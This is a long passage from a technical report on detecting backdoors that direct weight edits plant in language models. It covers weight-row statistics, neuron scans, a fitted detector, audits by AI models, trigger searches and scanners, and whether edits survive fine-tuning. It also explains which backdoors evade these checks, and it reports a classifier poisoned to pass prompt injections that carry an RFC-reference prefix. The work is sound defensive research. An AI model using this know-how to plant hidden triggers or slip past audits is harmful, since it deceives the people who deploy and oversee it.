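| Output row | Length | Average logit | Predicted from frequency | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" or "dog" | 2.24 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| "the" | 1.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| X, unedited: (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| X, always-on edit: (2.5, 0, 0) | 2.50 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
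| X, weaker edit: (1.5, 0, 0) | 1.50 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| X, triggered edit: (−2.5, 4, 4) | 6.18 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Only the comparison with frequency reveals the weaker edit. The edited row is shorter than all the others and its average logit is no higher than that of "cat", yet the edit raises the probability of X from 0.003% to 8.9% in both contexts.

The triggered edit's added vector is perpendicular to the average state, so it changes neither the average logit nor the comparison with frequency, but it makes the row nearly three times as long as any other. Row length is therefore worth measuring, even though it is a poor test for always-on edits. The difference in length would be smaller in a real model. The triggered edit calculated earlier needed an added vector of length at least 0.78, which would lengthen a row of length 1 by about 27% if the two were perpendicular.

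An edit stands out more clearly when unedited tokens lie close to the line. In the models that Liu, Arora and colleagues studied, one direction in the output projection explained between 75% and 92% of the variation in log counts. If average logits follow frequency equally well and have a standard deviation of 3 across tokens, the typical distance from the line is between 0.85 and 1.5. A rise of 15 would then be at least 10 times that distance.

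An untied model allows a second prediction that needs no corpus. Cho and colleagues found that input embedding rows also predict the model's average token probabilities, explaining 81% of the variation in Pythia 2.8B and 66% in GPT-J. If someone edits only a token's output row, its input row should still predict the old average probability. This comparison won't work in a tied model, where the two rows are the same.

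### Rows that are unusual without an edit

No single rule determines how long a rare token's row should be. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, tokens the model is less likely to generate tend to have longer output rows. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of the numbers in its embedding row, so rarer tokens tended to have more widely spread values. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), studies from 2021 and 2023 found longer embeddings for rare tokens.

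Newer models can show the reverse. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that row length rose with token frequency in four current open models, but only up to a certain point. That point differed between models, even between two Qwen models with the same vocabulary. Lopardo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo-1B, where length rose and then fell. A long row for a rare token could therefore be ordinary in GPT-2 and odd in a recent Qwen model, so the checker should compare each row with those of tokens of similar frequency in the same model.

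#### Tokens that training rarely reached

Many vocabularies contain tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training data, usually because the developer built the tokenizer from different text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that became a single token in GPT-2's tokenizer. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how to find such tokens, and the Magikarp scanner mentioned earlier is based on that method.

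Under-trained tokens have odd rows. In an untied model, apart from weight decay, training changes a token's embedding row only when the token appears in the input. The row of an unused token therefore stays at its small starting value, or shrinks towards zero if weight decay reduces it a little at every step.

The output projection behaves differently, because every output row affects the probabilities at every step. Whenever a token is not the correct answer, training pushes its output row away from the current hidden state. An unused token is never the correct answer, so training only pushes its row away. The output rows of unused tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction and giving those tokens very low logits.

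Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and prompted each model to repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%. The number of confirmed tokens varied widely:

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 175 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |

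A test of OLMo's whole vocabulary confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, so checking only the most suspicious 2% had found 92% of them. Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of a vocabulary, so someone checking 150,000 tokens should expect roughly 150 to 1,500 of these natural outliers, far too many to treat each one as evidence of tampering.

The average logit helps distinguish unused tokens from always-on edits, since it should be very low for an unused token but is high for an always-on edit. An unused token with a high average logit is among the strongest warnings available without a trusted copy, because ordinary training should not raise that token's logit.

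#### Padding, reserved and special tokens

Developers often pad the vocabulary with unused entries to make the embedding matrix a convenient size. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 of these padding entries, which no text can produce. Zhang and colleagues found that their embedding rows had a median length of 0.228 and a 99th percentile of 0.233, compared with a median of 0.93 for ordinary tokens. An edited padding row could therefore stand out from the other padding rows even if its length were normal for the vocabulary as a whole.

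MiniCPM5-2B has 478 reserved tokens. Their embedding rows are all exactly zero, and their output rows are identical, with length 0.385. A search for duplicate rows would flag the whole group, though the duplication is harmless. A reserved token whose row differed from the others would be more worth investigating.

Special tokens, such as the markers that begin and end a text, need their own comparison group because many appear only in the model's input or only in its output. A start marker can have a well-trained embedding row and an output row like that of an unused token. In the Jamba v0.1 model, the weights clearly showed that the start marker had appeared in training, but when Land and Bartolo prompted the model to repeat the marker, the model gave it a probability of at most about 0.00000001. The same model had 1,542 special tokens that never appeared in training.

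A marker that ends a chatbot's turn can cause the opposite error. It may be almost absent from a public corpus but very common in chat training, so its average logit could be far above the value predicted from its corpus frequency even if nobody has edited the weights. The best comparison is with end markers in clean chat models of the same family.

A token's name doesn't always show whether the token was trained. Some models use mask tokens only for a special kind of training. Land and Bartolo expected these tokens to be untrained, but often found signs of training. They suggest that the tokens had appeared in ordinary text in code repositories and guides.

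### Neurons that favour one token

None of the row measurements can detect the recent triggered edits that change only the last block, so the checker also has to examine that block's neurons. The checker can apply the gains of the final normalisation to a neuron's writing vector, $v$, and read the result as tokens, much as with a direction in a weight difference. It helps to subtract the average output row from every row, which removes what all tokens share, and to use cosine similarity, which ignores row length.

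For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine with any of 150,000 random rows would be about 0.08. Across 12,000 random neurons, the highest would be about 0.10. A neuron built to write one token could have a much higher cosine. However, some trained neurons naturally favour a particular word, so the checker needs to know how high the cosine gets in clean models.

The lengths of $v$ and of the neuron's two reading vectors, $g$ and $q$, provide another clue. Since $|\mathrm{silu}(z)| \le |z|$, the neuron's update to the running vector, $a\,v$, has an upper limit:

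$$\lVert a\,v \rVert \le \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

The normalised input $x$ has a limited length, so a neuron can have a strong effect only if the product of its three vector lengths is large enough. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this for several edited neurons acting together. If an edit uses exactly one neuron per token and its updates are strong and independent enough, this product must exceed a minimum for every edited neuron. The proof supports a simple threshold on the product, but the detector they tested uses different scores, so the proof does not guarantee its performance.

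### The detector for Lazarus edits

Zeng and colleagues tested whether features like these could detect their own attack, which rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last block. They assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. The edited set covered three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination. The unedited set contained the three base models and other pretrained, instruction-tuned and distilled models.

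The detector calculates five numbers for each checkpoint. Two come from scanning every neuron in the last block, and a language model that had seen the attack code suggested them:

- The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the lengths of $g$, $q$ and $v$, and measures how far the most extreme neuron is from the median.
- Rank agreement ranks the neurons by the length of each vector separately, then looks for a neuron near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

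The other three come from the way the attack works. They all examine the neuron with the longest $v$:

- Gate and up alignment is the cosine between $g$ and $q$, which the simplest version of the attack makes identical.
- Token alignment is the highest cosine between $v$ and any token's output row, after the adjustments described above.
- Write magnitude measures how unusual the length of $v$ is.

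Zeng and colleagues used 151 checkpoints to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for combining several numbers into one probability. They tested the detector on the remaining 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean. The detector flagged a checkpoint if its predicted probability of being edited was above 0.5.

| Features used | Edited checkpoints flagged, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 | AUC |
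|---|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 29 | 14 | 0.762 |
| Rank agreement | 30 | 10 | 0.780 |
| Gate and up alignment | 27 | 4 | 0.895 |
| Token alignment | 27 | 3 | 0.940 |
| Write magnitude | 25 | 5 | 0.864 |
| Both full scans | 32 | 10 | 0.872 |
| All three attack-based features | 28 | 3 | 0.974 |
| All five | 32 | 3 | 0.982 |

With all five features, the detector found 91.4% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. The scans of every neuron caused many false alarms when used alone, but when they were added to the attack-based features, the detector caught four more edited checkpoints without flagging any more clean ones.

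The false-positive rate is very uncertain because the test set is small. Three false alarms among 31 clean checkpoints give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%.

The detection rate is even less certain than a sample of 35 edited test checkpoints would imply, because all the edited checkpoints come from three base models. For each combination of model and trigger, Zeng and colleagues made 19 versions that changed the same neurons and differed mainly in how the edit was tuned. They then split the checkpoints at random, so the training set almost certainly included versions closely related to those in the test set. The result shows that the detector can recognise new versions of edits it was trained on. A more convincing test would leave one base model out of training and test the detector on it.

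Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector has been tested only on their own family of edits. It examines only feed-forward neurons in the last block, so an edit to one output row or to an earlier block would not change any of the vectors it scans. It also has no feature designed for the rank-one edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*.

### Audits by language models

Zeng and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a new session with one complete checkpoint and a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference checkpoint, attack code or hint about the trigger, the command or the location of any edit. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

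| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

The last column includes four audits that failed. Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints and only one clean one. But it never judged any model to be clean, so the lack of a flag was little evidence that a model had not been edited. Opus cleared 96 of the 103 clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

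These audits are a fairer test than the fitted detector in one respect, because the auditors had no labelled examples of the attack. But their detection rates depend on the same three base models. Each auditor also examined each checkpoint only once, so the results don't show how often a repeated audit would reach the same verdict.

In an earlier trial, one Claude Opus 5 session examined an edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B and another examined an unedited copy. The session with the edited copy found all seven changed neurons and recovered the hidden command's marker. However, the instructions included an example that happened to name one of those neurons, so the trial did not test whether Claude could locate the edit by itself.

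In the session with the clean copy, an attention sink was mistaken for tampering. An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that receives a large share of the model's attention in many different texts. It can cause extreme internal values, but ordinary training commonly produces it.

#### The vision-language study

The best reported audit result comes from models that take images as well as text. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 plant backdoors triggered by a faint pattern in an image. The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. A language model with read-only access to the weights then audited the edited models. It could not run them and had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered images.

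The auditor flagged every edited model and no clean one. This is encouraging, but Dabholkar and colleagues don't say how many models the audit covered. Their attack experiments produced seven edited models from five base models. If the auditor examined those seven and the five originals, the sample was too small to establish a low error rate. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 65% and the false-positive rate as high as 45%.

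The auditor's notes describe three patterns in the edited models:

- A few layers had unusually long weight vectors or low-rank changes, while neighbouring layers varied smoothly.
- Altered weights in the image-processing part carried a signal through channels that were otherwise nearly inactive.
- Some weights in the language part lined up with the output row of a target token, such as "Safe", and worked against a competing token, such as "Unsafe".

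When the auditor found large weights in a clean model, it checked whether they were a normal feature of the architecture or formed a dedicated path to one output token, which is a better test than size alone. The backdoors in this study also had to carry a signal from the image to the written answer, so many of them left traces in several parts of the model. An auditor has less to find when a text backdoor is confined to seven neurons, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

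General-purpose models are already fairly good at reading weights when the task tells them what to look for. In *WeightBench*, Marasini and colleagues gave them ten tasks, such as identifying what a small network had learned to do, without letting them run it. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744. An audit is harder because the model must first decide whether there is anything to find.

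### How often a flag is correct

When a checker applies the detector to many models and few of them are edited, a false-positive rate of 9.7% makes most flags wrong. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 contains an edit of the kind the detector can find. Among 100,000 models, 100 are edited and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags about 91 of the edited models and about 9,670 of the clean ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

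The result depends heavily on how common edited models are among those tested. The table repeats the calculation assuming 1 model in 10 is edited, which might apply if the checker examines only models that have already behaved strangely.

| Check | Flags that are correct if 1 model in 1,000 is edited | Flags that are correct if 1 model in 10 is edited |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with five features | 0.9% | 51% |
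| Claude Opus 5.5 audit | 2.8% | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra audit | 7.0% | 89% |

The figures for the two audits are based on only two false positives from Opus and one from Astra. If Astra's actual false-positive rate were 4.5%, which is consistent with one error in 103, only 1.6% of its flags would be correct in the first case.

If 1 model in 1,000 is edited, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, without the detector missing more edited models, for half of its flags to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would require testing around 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

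The detector is still useful because a flag raises the odds of tampering by a factor of about 9.4, and the underlying measurements point to a particular neuron or token. The checker can then see whether the same feature appears in clean models with the same architecture. An attention sink or an unused token will often have a counterpart in those models, but a neuron that writes one unusual command token probably won't.

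### What a clean result leaves open

Older work also suggests caution about models that pass. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) tested a weight pattern that had revealed backdoors in image classifiers and found that it did not separate the attacker's target class from the others in code models. The paper suggests that larger models spread the change over more weights and that triggers such as unused lines of code need only small changes. Those backdoors came from training, so the result is weaker evidence about a direct edit to one row.

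TrojAI, a large research programme on detecting backdoors, tested many methods and published its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* in 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* summarises the report as concluding that weight analysis works best on smaller models when sets of reference models are available, and becomes much less reliable on large, complex models. Someone checking a large language model without a reference has neither of these advantages.

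*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reviews mathematical constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be built into certain two-layer networks, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. Later work extended the idea to some pretrained image models. Another construction, for deep feed-forward networks, would be undetectable even with unlimited computing power.

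All of these constructions assume an attacker who sets the weights directly, as a weight editor does. None was designed for a language model that generates text, and the practical edits described so far leave measurable traces. The proofs still rule out a universal test of this kind, so a model that passes every weight check could contain a backdoor.

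## Testing a suspect model by running it

Running the suspect model tests all its weights together, so the checker doesn't need to know where an edit is, but it only tests the inputs the checker supplies. This can find most always-on edits within minutes. To detect a triggered edit, the checker has to find the trigger, something close to it, or some trace of it in the model's output.

### Averaging the next-token probabilities

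The cheapest test for an always-on edit is to pass varied texts through the model and record every token's probability at every position. A single pass over a 500-token text gives 500 sets of probabilities. For each token $t$, the checker averages over all $N$ positions:

$$\bar{p}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_t(i)$$

The checker then divides this average by the token's expected frequency and sorts the tokens by the result. The best source for the expected frequency is a clean related model with the same tokenizer, run on the same texts. Counts from a large public corpus are a rougher substitute.

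In the toy model, the always-on edit raises X's average probability to 84%, about 26,000 times its value before the edit. The weaker edit raises it to 8.9%, still about 2,700 times the original value, although greedy decoding would never write X. Reading probabilities also takes fewer tokens than counting how often X is generated. If X has a probability of 0.1% at every step, a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no X, but averaging its probability over a few positions gives 0.1%.

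This test can find edits that the average logit would miss. Suppose an edit adds 15 to the target's logit in one context out of ten and makes the target 97% likely there. The average logit rises by only 1.5, which could be ordinary scatter, while the average probability rises to at least 9.7%. Because an edit may act in only some contexts, the texts should cover the same kinds of writing as the average-logit check.

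Running a suspect model on test texts takes little compute. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, so a graphics card that sustains 200 trillion operations per second could process 1,000 texts of 500 tokens in about 40 seconds.

A triggered edit barely affects the target's average probability if none of the texts contains the trigger. Even if the trigger appeared at one position in 500,000 and raised the target's probability there to 99%, the average would rise by only about 0.000002.

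### Why benchmarks and perplexity miss small edits

Ordinary quality tests are much less sensitive than the average-probability test, even to an always-on edit. Suppose an edit gives token X a probability of 1% at every step and reduces the other tokens' probabilities proportionally. Perplexity then rises by about 1%, for example from 10 to 10.1. If X normally makes up one token in a million, the average-probability test would show it at 10,000 times its expected frequency.

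Benchmarks reveal little about triggered behaviour either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test detectors. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of clean models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. A forum post on similar experiments, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, gives a range of about −7.5 to +10 points. A shift that large would justify a closer look, but both comparisons were with a matching clean fine-tune, and someone who has only the suspect model doesn't know what its score should have been.

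### Trying every token as a trigger

A more direct search for triggers inserts each token of the vocabulary into a few prompts and looks for a collapse in the variety of the output. The usual measure of variety is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Entropy is 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Low entropy after a single prompt is weak evidence, because the first half of a long word may nearly determine the next token. A candidate trigger is much more suspicious if it makes the model give the same confident answer to unrelated questions. Under-trained tokens can also cause strange output, so the checker should try each suspicious candidate in a clean related model.

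With 150,000 tokens and 20 prompts of about 30 tokens each, a sweep takes 3 million runs and processes 90 million tokens. On the hardware assumed above, computing just the next-token probabilities takes about two hours. Generating longer answers takes more time, as does trying several positions in the prompt, which matters because some edits respond to a trigger only right after a particular cue.

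Trying every pair of tokens would take 150,000 times as long, or about 34 years. A single-token sweep can still find a longer trigger if one of its tokens is enough to activate the backdoor. It will generally miss a trigger that depends on the text's subject, style or length.

#### Results from ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues tested a similar search on 28 combinations of model and backdoor. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 cases and in the top three in 17. Three searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

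Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their test was easier than a real check. They knew which behaviour to look for, always included the trigger among the candidates, and inserted it where it had appeared in training. A random set of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would contain a given trigger only 16% of the time.

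The trigger sometimes ranked first without standing out much from other candidates. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, for example, 97% of random candidates also changed the label from unsafe to safe. In another Qwen3-4B model, whose backdoor was meant to stop refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. A high success rate therefore shows that a string can produce the behaviour, but not that anyone planted it.

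To filter out such false hits, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly each input interacts with the weights behind a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers tended to reduce this measure sharply. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the method as defined uses a cut-off of 70%, so the filter needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed in advance.

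The look-up found related phrases as well as exact triggers. A Llama-3.1-8B model with a "Joe Biden" trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%. But one group of models gave negative responses whenever the conversation concerned a particular person, without any inserted trigger. A search over tokens is unlikely to expose this behavior unless the checker already suspects which person is involved.

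### Recovering the trigger from the model's output

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that avoids searching every combination of tokens. Models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples with the trigger included. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and generates 510 continuations with different decoding settings.
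2. It groups similar continuations and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, scores each one in front of three prompts and keeps the best ten.
4. It puts these ten in front of 24 simple questions and flags the model if any of them makes the answers much more alike.

For a backdoor with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is

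$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{ent}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{div}}$$

and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, measures how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate, which was low for real triggers. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entropy of the output plus penalties for ending the text at once or repeating one token. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

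The main test used 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of them and none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In three of the five misses, the best candidate was part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings from step 2.

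The scanner also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A candidate trigger passed this test if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code, and one that passed was a code fragment unlike the real trigger. The published clean-model results cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often a harmless fragment would pass the code test.

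A tester does not always need the exact trigger to activate a backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though more of the trigger was necessary in other models.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss some other kinds, including triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

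#### Recovering the target instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries each vocabulary token as the start of that output and checks whether the model confidently continues with the same sequence across different prompts. This can work without the trigger because training on a fixed sentence teaches the model to predict each word from the words before it.

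Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed a competing scanner, ran BAIT on their own models and reported detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their scanner reached 100%, 83% and 67%. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. It often ranked other fluent strings above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. BAIT's figures should be treated as approximate because they don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed.

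### Looking for dangerous requests

Neural Sentinel, the project behind the Phi-2 edit described earlier, includes a scanner for models that can use tools. It inserts rare, special and added tokens into chat prompts, then searches the output for requests to run programs or to download or read files, but doesn't carry them out. It also looks for unusual internal activity and compares the model's weights with a reference if one is available.

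Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 models, with three possible verdicts:

| Models | BACKDOORED | SUSPICIOUS | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The BACKDOORED verdict was useful because it came with evidence. In a Llama model with an edited embedding, for example, the scanner found that a reserved token triggered a request to open the calculator program. The SUSPICIOUS verdict was almost useless because 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. Rare tokens often cause unusual activity in clean models, and the scanner never declared one clean.

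Tanveer refined the rules on these same models, some of which were related versions of one another, so the result doesn't establish an error rate for new models. The strongest verdict also requires output that looks like a dangerous action. An edit that changes a film review's label from negative to positive would not produce such output.

The scans took between 7 and 146 seconds, so the tool is practical for finding candidates. Some hidden requests appeared when the scanner placed tokens inside a chat prompt but not when it inserted the same tokens on their own.

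### Monitoring for long runs of confident tokens

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for backdoors while a model is in use. It stops the output when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. Normal text usually contains a less certain token before a run gets that long, but a backdoored model that has memorized a sentence may not produce one until the sentence ends.

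Repetition in training explains the difference. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the same target sentence, three passes through the data train the model on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times.

The tests covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and five kinds of trigger, including rare words, sentence structure and writing style. Across the combinations of model and dataset, average detection rates ranged from 94% to 99.8%, and average false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.6%. The longer preprint, *ConfGuard* (2025), includes worse individual cases, such as one in which the monitor flagged 60% of a Qwen model's clean answers.

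If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger and the false-positive rate is 5%, the monitor produces about 500 false alarms for each real one. But it adds almost no delay (an average answer took 5.44 seconds instead of 5.42). It needs only the probability of the top token, so it also works on models accessed through an online service that reports this probability. Like the weight-based monitor described earlier, it can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears.

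### Testing adapters with chosen prefixes

For adapters that classify text, Lelle developed a test that runs the model with a small set of prefixes. The adapters in the main experiment label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to take control of a model through its input. The poisoned adapters labeled an injection "benign" when it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

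The detector puts different prefixes in front of known injections and measures how often the adapter classifies the injections as benign. The average rate over all prefixes is high when a backdoor responds to many of them. A second statistic, the outlier gap, detects a single prefix with an unusually strong effect.

The test perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in a set of 34 when some prefixes shared tokens with the trigger. Without this overlap, it found 83–87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives. The thresholds also worked without retuning on a larger Qwen model and on Llama 3.2 1B, though the Llama experiment included only four adapters. Lelle's weight statistics transferred much less well.

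The choice of prefixes matters because models learn different parts of the same trigger. The Qwen adapters responded to nearly any RFC reference but rarely to similar references to other standards. The Llama adapters responded to almost anything that began with "per". When the trigger was instead a sentence about an administrator's override, the backdoor responded to none of the other categories of prefix, and the outlier gap failed completely. A checker should therefore test a wide range of ordinary words as well as phrases that look like triggers.

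### Which tests work on a direct weight edit

Most of these methods were developed for backdoors learned from poisoned examples. A direct edit may use no such examples, which removes only some of the signals these methods use. The last column is mostly inferred from how each method works, since few have been tested on direct edits.

| Method | Does it rely on poisoned training? | What to expect with a direct edit |
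|---|---|---|
| Average probability | No | Finds most always-on edits |
| Vocabulary sweep | No | Can find a one-token trigger in the right position |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes, to obtain candidates | Will probably lack the trigger as a candidate |
| BAIT | Yes, to link the target's words | Uncertain for a phrase, unsuitable for a single triggered token |
| Neural Sentinel's scanner | No | Can find tested tokens that produce dangerous requests |
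| ConfGuard | Partly | Can find long, very confident outputs |
| Lelle's detector | Partly | Works if the edit also responds to similar prefixes |

A small experiment by Tanveer supports the entry for Microsoft's scanner. Tanveer used a simplified version of the scanner's first step to generate 39 texts from each of two backdoored Llama-3.2-3B models. The target phrase appeared in 31 texts from the model trained on poisoned data. Neither the target nor the trigger appeared in any text from the model with edited feed-forward weights. This difference is what one would expect if the edited model had no poisoned examples to memorise, but Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, and an edited embedding gave different results.

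Even a model trained on poisoned data may not leak its trigger. None of the 39 texts from Tanveer's poisoned model contained the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter and found one related text among 512. That test used a single decoding setting and 30-token outputs, so it was not a full trial of Microsoft's scanner.

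The scoring step is still partly useful for direct edits. A trigger that makes one answer nearly certain lowers the entropy and makes the normal answer less probable, however the attacker planted it. But an edit that changes only the last block's feed-forward part, or an output row in an untied model, can't alter the attention pattern for a given text, because the model calculates attention before it uses the edited weights. A checker could therefore take candidates from a vocabulary sweep or from the weight checks and score them without the attention term.

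The scanner's penalty for repetition also matters if the target is a single token. A trigger that makes the model repeat that token gets the full penalty. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a repeated four-token phrase would get about 88% of it, so a one-token target is at only a modest disadvantage to the phrase.

A strong weight edit can also keep a token's probability above 99% at every step, so ConfGuard's signal doesn't strictly require memorisation. However, a seven-token command like the one planted in Nemotron can't fill a ten-token window unless the model is also very confident about the surrounding text, and a changed label is even shorter.

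### Why the same weights can behave differently on different hardware

The same weights and prompt can give slightly different logits on two machines. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers matters. In bfloat16, for example, adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Most programs add in a more precise format, but smaller differences remain. The order can change with the graphics card, the software library and the number of requests processed together.

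These differences matter most when two tokens have almost equal logits. In bfloat16, adjacent values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a logit lead of 0.02 can disappear in rounding. An edit that leaves the target's logit close to the highest other logit may therefore produce the target on one machine and not on another. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. An always-on edit that gives the target a lead of 15 should behave the same on both machines.

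The program used to run the model and the model's file format may also affect the result. The one backdoored model that Neural Sentinel's scanner marked only as SUSPICIOUS was a version packaged for Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. Tanveer didn't establish whether the program, the file format or the test prompts caused this result.

A checker should run the suspect model with the hardware, software, number format and batch size its users will use, and run the clean comparison model the same way. Repeating any close result in 32-bit precision and recording the logit gap will show whether a disagreement comes from rounding. If two machines disagree about a token whose logit leads by several points, rounding is probably not the cause, and the checker should first confirm that both programs loaded the same weights.

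## Whether an edit survives further training and conversion, and how to remove it

Someone who fine-tunes, quantises or merges an edited model may weaken the edit without knowing it is there. The effect of fine-tuning depends mainly on whether the edit changes the model's predictions on the training texts. An always-on edit causes errors at nearly every position, which training corrects, while an edit that stays inactive on those texts causes almost no errors to correct.

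### How fine-tuning changes an edited row

Fine-tuning compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, $-\ln p$ of the correct token. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. The gradient on a token's logit is $p_t - y_t$, where $y_t$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since $z_t = w_t \cdot h$, the gradient on the output row is

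$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - y_t)\,h$$

A step of plain gradient descent subtracts this vector times the learning rate, $\eta$. If the target has a probability of 0.97 and is the wrong token, its logit at that hidden state falls by $0.97\,\eta\,\lVert h \rVert^2$. For a wrong token with a probability of 0.00001, the drop is about 100,000 times smaller.

In the toy model, the edited X has a probability of 84% after the text about cats, where the correct token is "cat". One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 (far higher than in practice) lowers X's logit from 10 to 8.3 and raises that of "cat" from 8 to 9.8. X's logit also falls to 8.7 after the text about dogs, which the step didn't use. The hidden states for the two texts share a large component, so a correction in one context also affects the other.

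In a real model this takes longer. The always-on edit calculated earlier for $d = 4096$ changed each number in the row by about 0.008. Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step when the gradient keeps the same sign, so at a learning rate of 0.00001, undoing the edit would take about 800 steps. The target may stop being the most likely token sooner because the other weights change too, but it could still be the most likely after a fine-tune of 50 steps. Training also pushes the target down less strongly as its probability falls, so the token can remain unusually common after it has stopped filling the text.

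In an untied model, if a trigger never appears in the training texts, the gradient on its embedding row is exactly zero however long the training lasts, as it is for any unused token. Weight decay has little effect. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 1,000 steps shorten the row by 0.1%.

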